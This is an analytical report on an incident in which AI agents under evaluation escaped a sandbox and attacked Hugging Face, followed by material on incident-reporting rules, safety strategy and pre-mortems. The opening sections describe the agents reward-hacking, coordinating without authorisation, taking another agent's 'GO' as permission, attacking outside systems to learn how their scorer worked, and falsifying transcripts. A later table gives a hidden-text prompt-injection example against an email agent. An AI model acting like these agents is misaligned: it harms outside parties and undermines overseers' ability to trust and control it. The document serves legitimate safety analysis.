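OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to four patterns of misalignment. The first is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, an agent in training that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. The second is that the agents rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The third is that the agents communicated without permission, and the fourth is that they adopted one another's goals. One agent had doubts about attacking Hugging Face until another posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

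Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted an outside investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 percent quickly took part. Those that took part generally recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some other agents refused and left.

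Most of the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check.

This is good evidence of misalignment, because the instructions were clear and the models understood that they were breaking them. Critics of OpenAI's security focus instead on the company's decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants and once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that a connection to a package store meant the environment had never been sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems. In Muncaster's *OpenAI*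 (2026), Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep holds humans responsible because they designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warnings.

OpenAI's own account supports them on several points. The first message board required no hacking, because OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the store. Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. Some staff had already raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

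However, the agents later exploited flaws in the store that even its maker didn't know about. Routine patching cannot fix a flaw that nobody has found, although further barriers can limit the damage. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the weakness was not limited to one careless company.

OpenAI accepts both explanations. It says that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time" and needed strengthening given what the models turned out to be able to do. Kai Chen made a similar point in September, remarking on unexpectedly fast progress. This is a reasonable explanation of how OpenAI designed the sandboxes, but a much weaker explanation of why the tests were still running in July, because by then the company's own staff had watched agents reach the internet and take over the store.

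Either a better-behaved model or a properly sealed sandbox would have prevented the intrusion, so the two explanations do not really compete, but they lead to different priorities. Developers already know how to remove a connection, issue separate credentials and switch on a monitor, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will stop when it should. Some of the misbehaviour was also easy to reduce. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its public products.

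### What OpenAI changed

By 25 July OpenAI had shut down the unreleased model behind most of the attacking agents and locked away its weights, the numbers that define it. It paused part of its next models' training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. The company is building sandboxes with more than one independent barrier between an agent and the internet. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. It is also training models to report when a task is impossible instead of looking for a way around it.

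The change most relevant to the missed warnings is that responders now have to justify letting an activity continue after one of the most severe alerts. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because it was correct.

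But the rule covers only the most severe alerts. OpenAI's example is crossing a critical security boundary, and someone might still have judged a scan during a hacking test to be less serious. The company is therefore writing down which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. If these definitions had existed in May, the team that saw the message board would have had to report it.

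### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to look at more data. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They could not read all this by hand, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught the agents making a number of errors and could not rule out deliberate deception. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

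The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators, who accepted no payment, say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text.

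OpenAI also set the scope. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned remedies. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when. The history of decisions above therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI and the employees who spoke to reporters.

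Jackson and Ford object that a company with a great deal at stake chose its investigators and what they saw. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, since OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and free access to its researchers. These judgements are compatible, and the investigators' last visit supports both. Their understanding of the incident changed greatly on that visit, when they first had much more complete data. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, they would have published a less accurate account, perhaps without knowing it. Cotra has since argued that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering this kind of access.

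### What the law required

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told Mission Local that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law covers a short list of events, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and only when they happen outside an evaluation. The intrusion injured nobody, and it began inside an evaluation, although its victims were outside it.

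While California's law was still a bill, amendments narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, which excluded near misses from those categories, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Booth describes the threshold in California and New York as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, the RAISE Act, says the version legislators passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed.

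The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting, but it also has a gap. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that made up about 95 percent of the attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up the rest, was on sale, so the duty may have applied through that model. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

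*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the intrusion to argue for wider rules. Zaheed Kara wrote the policy brief, which the AI governance research organisation GovAI published on 18 September 2026. Kara notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The brief recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases, including near misses, would lead to an independent investigation, for which developers would have to preserve specified data. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. The brief also proposes better ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner who was attacking it, something it did not know for days.

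Had these rules been in force, OpenAI might have had to report the events of late May or 27 June, depending on how the rules defined a near miss. Nobody at the company treated those events as near misses at the time. A rule based on observable behaviour, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, would be easier to follow than one that requires staff to judge how close they came to disaster. Companies may also hesitate to report events that could be used against them. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had told it to preserve documents. The brief therefore suggests trying out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly, much as the FAA does for pilots.

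## The argument for designing ahead and the argument for learning by trial

Rules on reporting near misses help AI companies learn from their mistakes. They do not settle whether a company can afford to learn that way, a question that people argued over for chemicals, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering long before it came up for AI. The case for designing ahead has four premises:

1. Some AI failures would cost too much to learn from.
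2. Smaller failures will not reliably come first and prompt people to act.
3. Developers can identify the important failure modes in advance.
4. Safeguards built on that knowledge will work, and somebody will keep them up.

The argument for designing ahead needs all four premises to hold. If small failures reliably came first and people acted on them, a developer could wait for those failures before designing safeguards. If nobody could tell which failures matter, early safeguards would protect against the wrong ones.

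### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky makes the best-known case for learning by trial in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that learning from error is usually the better strategy. *Risk and Safety*, by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, defines the two approaches. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it, so people must know what the harm will be, how probable it is and what would stop it. Resilience means recovering from harm and learning from it. That takes general resources, such as money, knowledge and organisation, which people can use on problems that nobody predicted.

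Holding every attachment the email agent wants to send until the user approves it is anticipation. A complete log of what the agent sends, a switch that withdraws every copy within minutes, and staff with time to investigate would add resilience, because they would help after a leak that no engineer had imagined. Resilience also takes planning, since the company has to set these up before it needs them, but it doesn't depend on correctly predicting what will go wrong.

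Wildavsky's reasoning rests partly on a "rule of sacrifice", which Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. Under this rule, a system as a whole stays safe only if its parts take risks, because parts that never face danger cannot adapt to it. Wildavsky called the opposite policy "trial without error". It forbids people to try something until they know it is harmless, so they never discover its benefits. He preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it.

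The long-run figures seem to support his view. The American death rate fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003, while industry introduced one new hazard after another. In reply, Short argues that governments helped lower the rate by monitoring public health, which is partly anticipation. An average death rate is also very weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster that has not happened yet.

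### Failures that cost too much to learn from

Trial and error works well only when the effects of an error are bearable and clear feedback arrives fairly soon, according to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States handled five risky technologies. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) discusses technologies that do not meet the first condition, because civilisation might not survive their failure.

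In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The disagreement is about how many dangers are like that and what people give up by treating a danger as one of them.

Precaution can cause deaths. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If AI raises incomes or speeds up medical research, delaying it does harm. People could also justify almost any delay by citing a catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability.

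Some dangers are also more manageable than they look. Morone and Woodhouse expected trial and error to fail for toxic chemicals, since persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. They found instead that farmers, scientists and regulators had repeatedly noticed and corrected mistakes with pesticides, although the delays slowed their learning.

These are good reasons to keep the premise narrow, but they do not refute it. People can weigh losses against gains only if they survive to enjoy the gains. The people who bear the losses may also not be the ones who gain, which Short says Wildavsky treats lightly. Hugging Face gained nothing from the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. A company running the email agent could learn from one misdirected letter and compensate the user. It could not do that if a stranger found a message that took over a million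 mailboxes in one morning, which is possible because every copy of the agent has the same flaws.

### Whether small failures come first

According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. If that happened, developers could prepare only by practising on weak systems and treating them with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI explains its initial decision not to release GPT-2, an early text generator. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, in which people make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Under its policy of "iterative deployment", it releases each system, studies how people use and misuse it, and gives society time to adapt.

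OpenAI also says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, so it does not rely on trial alone. But according to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the document set a burden of proof that favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence may not exist until the harm has begun.

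The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's "continuity hypothesis" is a broader version of OpenAI's view. He debated it with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), and gave three reasons for expecting plenty of warning. Progress will probably be continuous by default, and researchers can make it more continuous by measuring the right things. The third reason is that without the hypothesis, people can justify burdensome measures against dangers that show no observable signs, just as they could by supposing that aliens might land tomorrow. This explains why continuity would be convenient for policymakers, but it is not evidence that progress will be continuous.

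Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer better evidence in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They point out that "rogue" agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public also reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, so on this view society was warned in time.

They also admit to several misjudgements. They concentrated on the wide release of models and paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly models could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

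The first two admissions weaken the case for waiting. If a dangerous failure can happen during testing, it can happen before iterative deployment begins, when only the company can notice the early signs. And small early failures help only if people act on the warnings. OpenAI had several such warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests go on. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a report of a related fault at another reactor apparently got lost among the many others sent to the regulator.

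Future failures may also give less warning. Agents that are bad at hiding their traces now may get better at it. In 2025, Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so that the public would suddenly face systems far more capable than the products it knew. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected much of the learning to require real use, but he agreed that evidence of companies giving AI broad authority internally would substantially change his views. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects his assumptions that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress.

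### How little a clean record proves

People who favour learning by trial can also point to all the trials in which nothing went wrong. A simple calculation shows how much weight that can bear. Suppose each of the email agent's replies has the same probability *p* of leaking something private, independently of the others. The probability that *n* replies in a row leak nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest leak rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

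(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent sends 1,000 test replies without a leak, the 95 percent upper bound on its leak rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. An agent that leaked at the upper bound and sent a million replies a day would leak about 3,000 times a day.

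To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about 3 million replies without a leak. At one reply a minute, the test would take nearly six years. A single leak would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million replies.

A popular agent would send 3 million replies within days of its release, so real use can reveal common failures much faster than testing can. But by then any leaks have already happened to real users, and the company can count only those that somebody notices. For the worst failures, each trial may be the release of a whole model rather than a single reply. Fifty releases without a catastrophe would still leave an upper bound of about 6 percent on the chance of one per release.

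Even these bounds assume that future trials resemble past ones. When the company puts a new model behind the email agent, *p* changes by an unknown amount, and strictly speaking *n* goes back to zero. The old record is still some evidence if the two models are similar, but the formula does not measure how much. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The new model may also have new abilities and be given new tasks, so the trials can differ most from the old ones when the stakes are higher.

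Attackers can make the assumption false even if the model stays the same. The 1,000 test replies may all have been answers to ordinary mail, but a stranger who wants to rob the user will try many messages and reuse any that works.

### Knowing enough in advance

Foresight has limits too. The sociologist David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, engineers could easily have altered the design of the car in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that millions of cars would cause.

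Guarding against the wrong danger can make things worse. According to a summary by Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to use one they know much less about. Likewise, if the email agent's developer makes its product much less useful to prevent a small risk, customers may switch to a rival that nobody has tested properly.

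But Collingridge was writing about the social effects of whole technologies, and a developer's question is often narrower. An engineer can see today that if an agent reads strangers' messages and can send private files, a stranger's message might cause it to send those files, even though nobody can predict how email agents will change office life in 20 years. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that people have tended to manage risks better when they understood how the harm would come about, even if the technology was new.

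Choosing among many plausible warnings is harder, but it does not require perfect prediction either. Morone and Woodhouse describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency set priorities among more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use by asking how much of each chemical companies produced, whether its structure resembled that of known carcinogens, and how people came into contact with it. The agency expected to miss some dangers. A developer could similarly rank the email agent's powers by how many people each could affect and whether anyone could undo the damage.

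In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) recommended keeping technologies easy to correct, rather than relying on better prediction, so that people can still change course when bad effects appear. For the email agent, that could mean not letting customers build their whole business around automatic replies before the company knows how to withdraw them.

### Whether the safeguards work and last

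A chapter in *Searching for Safety* asks whether adding safety devices to nuclear plants makes them safer. A backup helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up. The email agent's developer might use a second AI model to check each reply for leaks, but a cleverly worded message that fools the first model may also fool the second, particularly if the company trained both in the same way.

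The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have accidents whatever their operators did, and he called these "normal accidents". The parts of such systems affect one another in ways nobody expects. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly reaches the others and leaves little time to step in. A group of AI agents that pass work to one another in seconds might well be such a system. These systems are equally a problem for safeguards that engineers design in advance and for resilience, which depends on having time to notice an error and respond.

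Narayanan raises a different objection, that many safeguards make the world more fragile. If they stop every small failure, people never build what he calls an "immune system", and the first failure that gets through may be large.

Safeguards also decay, and designing them in advance does little good if no one maintains them. In 1984, a tank of toxic gas burst at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killing at least 2,000 people. The plant had safeguards against such a release, but Morone and Woodhouse report that someone had switched off the tank's cooling unit, apparently to save money. The equipment for burning off escaping gas was out of service for repairs, and the spare tank was full.

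A developer can avoid some of these problems by removing a dangerous power instead of adding a device to control it. If the email agent cannot send attachments, nobody has to maintain a filter for them. A ten-minute delay before each reply is sent would loosen the coupling by giving the user time to cancel. A safeguard can also preserve the lessons of small failures. If the mail server records every leak it blocks, the company can study these near misses without losing any letters. But the record is useful only if somebody reads it, and the company still has to make sure nobody turns off the server's checks when they become annoying.

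### Trials behind a barrier

In practice, people can combine designing ahead with learning by trial. Morone and Woodhouse recommend changing a problem until trial and error becomes safe enough to use. If errors could be disastrous, people should protect themselves against the worst consequences before experimenting. If feedback is slow, they can try several alternatives at once, and if the causes are unclear, they can run smaller trials under tighter control.

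Their best example is genetic engineering. In the mid-1970s, many scientists feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and start epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all others, using both physical barriers and organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then deliberately tested some of the worst cases. As the test results and experience proved reassuring, the institutes relaxed the rules step by step, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most containment requirements.

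OpenAI responded similarly when its model for very long tasks misbehaved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access with better safeguards. OpenAI sees this as evidence for iterative deployment. It is a good argument for controlled trials, provided the controls hold. On 19 July, the day before OpenAI published this account, its staff stopped another test that was supposed to be isolated, because agents had escaped from it.

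Genetic engineers had an easier problem than AI developers because they could test their worst fears in a laboratory, and bacteria do not look for flaws in the containment rules, as an AI system might. AI developers who want to learn by trial therefore need to design safeguards beforehand, at least for the trial itself.

How much harm is acceptable when learning by trial is partly a question of values. How bad an AI failure could get and whether smaller failures will come first and prompt action are factual questions, and the evidence comes largely from how AI systems and the companies that run them behave. Whether developers can find the important failure modes and whether their safeguards will work and last are also factual questions, but the answers may differ by method. For example, an exercise that is good at finding ways for the email agent to leak a letter may do nothing to keep the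 hold on attachments switched on.

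## Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise more than 30 years ago. It takes about an hour and needs no working product, so the email agent's developer could run one as soon as it has a plan.

The exercise is easy to confuse with three others:

- In brainstorming, people discuss what might go wrong with a plan that they still expect to work. In a pre-mortem the leader announces the failure as a fact, and people write alone before anyone speaks.
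- In worst-case planning, people ask how bad things could get. In a pre-mortem they ask what caused the failure, and the answer can be something dull.
- Red teaming requires something to attack, whereas a pre-mortem requires only a plan.

Pre-mortems partly serve to get people to say what they already think. McDermott (2023), of the American research organisation MITRE, describes a 2022 class at which Klein let the audience read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke until Klein asked who had silently questioned the agenda. People then quickly raised their hands, having noticed several things that could have made the class harder to follow. In a pre-mortem, the task is to find such flaws, so pointing one out no longer looks like an attack on a colleague.

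### Klein's procedure

The US National Weather Service condenses the steps from a 2003 book by Klein in a handout, NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*:

1. Everyone learns the plan before the meeting.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees that the plan has ended in a total, embarrassing disaster. The ball is too cheap to show the cause.
3. Each person takes three minutes to write down every reason they can think of.
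4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, and a facilitator writes it on a whiteboard. They keep going round the room until the lists are exhausted.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying items and arranges another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team takes the list out again and looks for signs that any of it is coming true.

Versions of the pre-mortem differ in their details. *The premortem*, a short review of the research by Collins, reports that in Klein's 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, the project manager reads out the first reason. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from the Energy Facility Contractors Group, whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, allows up to 20 minutes of silent writing. It also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely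 to question the team's assumptions.

### A pre-mortem on the email agent

Suppose six people meet eight weeks before the planned release. The leader tells them that a year has passed, the company has withdrawn the agent, and customers are suing. Four of them write down these reasons:

| Written by | Reason for the failure | Design change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security engineer | A stranger's message contained an order in white text on a white background, and the agent obeyed it by forwarding password-reset links | The mail server hides messages with reset links or login codes from the agent |
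| Support worker | The agent and another company's automatic reply answered each other all weekend | The server limits how many replies the agent can send in one conversation |
| Lawyer | The agent accepted a supplier's price, and the supplier held the user to it | The agent can only draft replies that agree to a price or a contract |
| Designer | Users received 50 approval requests a day and approved them all without looking, including one for a medical letter | The server asks only when a file is going to someone who has never received one from this user |

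The fifth person writes that the model was not good enough. McDermott advises facilitators to push for answers more specific than "budget, time, or management", so the leader asks what the model did, to whom, and in which message.

The four design changes vary in strength. The limit on replies is simple to enforce, but the lawyer's change works only if software can recognise when the agent has written an agreement. The designer has found a failure mode in the hold on attachments, the safeguard the company was relying on. But the designer's proposed change would let a letter go to the wrong person if that person had received a file before. The team would have to decide which of the two failures is worse, and a pre-mortem has no step for that.

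The team could choose which risks to address first using a method from EFCOG, in which each person places three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most. This takes a couple of minutes, but the risks that worry people most may not be the most likely ones.

### The 30 percent claim

In an experiment reported in a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. People who recommend pre-mortems often cite this result as a 30 percent improvement in foresight, and Collins shows how the figure's meaning changed.

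In his 2007 article, Klein reported the result as a 30 percent gain in people's ability to "correctly identify" why things turn out as they do, which is a much stronger claim than the 1989 experiment supports. If a team lists 13 reasons instead of ten, we can't tell from that experiment whether the three extra reasons are the best on the list or worthless. EFCOG later attached Klein's article to its own paper, cited it for an increase of up to 30 percent in the ability to identify risks, and recommended pre-mortems to nuclear sites across the United States.

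### Does it find failure modes, and the ones that matter?

Teams that try the method do identify specific ways their projects could fail. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* describes how Bettin, Steelman and colleagues used it in 2022 on their own project, a tablet that people with little computer experience could borrow from a library to reach a human tutor by video. Six team members spent about an hour and a half on two pre-mortems. They listed 30 failures and 33 solutions, and 15 of the solutions were new to everyone in the team. They also realised that they had only worked with librarians who were enthusiastic about the project, and that other librarians might make the device sound difficult. They had no comparison group, though, so an hour and a half of ordinary discussion might have worked as well.

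Controlled comparisons have had mixed results. In 2017, researchers at Michigan Technological University reported two laboratory experiments comparing the pre-mortem with worst-case planning. In the first, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the second, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those doing a pre-mortem gave more reasons. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team with time for both might learn something from each.

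The best evidence on whether the reasons matter comes from an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* defines a "black swan" as a potentially catastrophic risk that is hard to predict and has no precedent. According to Collins, the researchers randomly divided the participants into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew which risks people had missed at the time.

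A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found more of these, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and were better at finding the risks that people had missed in the real case. The last result is the most impressive because it doesn't depend on the panel's judgment. But the 101 participants made up only about 20 teams, and they all worked on the same scenario.

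EFCOG collected 39 pre-mortems held over nearly eight years at Savannah River, a US nuclear site in South Carolina, in which staff identified 1,232 risks. The average session lasted about three hours and yielded 32 risks, and the most productive yielded 60. Some of the projects later compiled a full risk register. Of the 425 risks in these registers, 313 (74 percent) had come from pre-mortems, and staff found the other 112 later by reviewing each part of the project in turn. About a fifth of the risks from pre-mortems were high or beyond anyone's control, and EFCOG says the later reviews found major and minor risks in essentially the same proportions as the pre-mortems.

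At Savannah River, later reviews kept finding serious risks after the pre-mortem, so a team that stops after a pre-mortem is likely to miss some. The 74 percent is not a detection rate, because the registers omit any risks that both methods missed. The pre-mortem also always came first, so it collected the obvious risks, most of which the later reviews might have found too.

A developer can get a rough idea of what it has missed by having two groups search separately. Suppose one group finds 30 ways for the email agent to fail, another finds 20, and 15 appear on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's failures. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 20 are half of the total, so there are about 40:

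30 × 20 / 15 = 40

Together, the two groups have found 35 different failures, which leaves about five that neither has found. The true number missed is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious failures, which makes their lists overlap more than they would if every failure were equally easy to think of.

### Does it change the design or reduce harm?

Pre-mortems reliably make people less confident. In a 2010 study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, which Collins summarises, 178 students evaluated a university's plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. Their confidence rose again after they thought of solutions, and it rose most in the pre-mortem group.

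*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, found a similar drop among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not differ from those who did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between groups and individuals doing a pre-mortem, but a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

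Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither study could test this because nobody carried out the plans. The rise in confidence afterwards could also be a problem, because a team that has listed 30 failures and 33 solutions may feel it has dealt with the failures when it has only written them down.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot on what people do after a pre-mortem. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball playoffs, made fantasy football predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a pre-mortem, while others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did none of these. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one also put more of the blame on things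 outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to try to improve their results.

These were individuals making personal predictions, and luck does decide many basketball games. Engineers also have more control over their product than fans have over a match. Still, the email agent's team could easily fill its list with outside causes such as clever hackers, careless users and bad luck. MITRE's version of the exercise partly addresses this by giving everyone two more minutes to write down what they personally could do to make a fiasco less likely.

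Teams building a product can also run a pre-mortem and leave their plans largely unchanged. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project to make a game. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to reduce the risk. They often worried that their games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Most thought of solutions, but surprisingly few revised their plans to make the games simpler. For an AI company, the equivalent of cutting levels would be to release the email agent unable to send attachments, which is probably the kind of change teams find hardest to make.

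Klein's procedure helps people imagine a failure, but it does not oblige anyone to act on what they say. The people who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face intrusion could already imagine a failure and needed someone to act on their warning. A company could add that obligation by requiring a named manager to accept or reject each of the top items in writing before release.

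Only one of these studies measured anything close to harm. In a field experiment, also from Michigan Technological University, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a pre-mortem for three and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other three. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. This is encouraging because the cadets performed better, rather than just writing longer lists. However, they got feedback within minutes on tasks they could see in front of them, whereas an AI developer might not learn for months that its agent had been leaking letters.

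Much of the favourable evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Elizabeth Veinott of Michigan Technological University co-wrote or supervised most of these studies, and Klein co-wrote the 2010 one. The results may still be right, but the largest set of experiments, by Gandhi and colleagues, is among the least favourable.

### What a team cannot imagine

A pre-mortem draws on what the people in the room know, which is sometimes enough. Collins retells Klein's story of a military project to build planning software. During the pre-mortem, a previously quiet team member said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

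It is harder to imagine a kind of failure that nobody in the room has met. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), which borrows the phrase "failures of imagination" from Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, points out that developers find it especially difficult to foresee harms unlike any they have seen. An engineer who had never heard of hidden instructions in emails would probably not have written the first row of the email agent's table.

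One remedy is to show people past incidents before they start. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that do something like this. One of them, Farsight, finds reports of incidents related to the AI product a developer is building and uses a language model to suggest possible harms. In the *Farsight* (2024) study, people listed the possible harms of an email or article summariser, practised with a tool on a different product, and then listed harms for the other summariser without help. People who had used Farsight thought of more harms than before, while those who had used a written guide thought of slightly fewer. The harms were no more likely or severe on average, so this was another gain in quantity.

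Past incidents are a limited guide. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of failures in a live AI agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new incidents, although they blocked 87 percent from happening again. The first result is weak evidence against the tests, because any new failure they prevented would not have been counted as an incident. The more useful finding is that the longest-lasting failures arose where simple parts met, even though each part worked correctly. A team that reviews the email agent one component at a time could miss these failures. Bettin and colleagues instead divided their project by stages of use (borrowing the tablet, using it and returning it), so each discussion involved both the software and the people around it.

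Even so, they warn that a pre-mortem "does not provide guarantees of completeness". They say that in high-hazard work it can complement more deliberate methods but not replace them.

### Candour and written records

People may speak less freely if they expect others to read what they say. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) draws on many pre-mortems that the two ran on American defence strategies. They feared that opponents inside the government would use the results to discredit a strategy, that someone would leak them to the press or Congress, and that participants would water a plan down in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They therefore ran the pre-mortems "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record".

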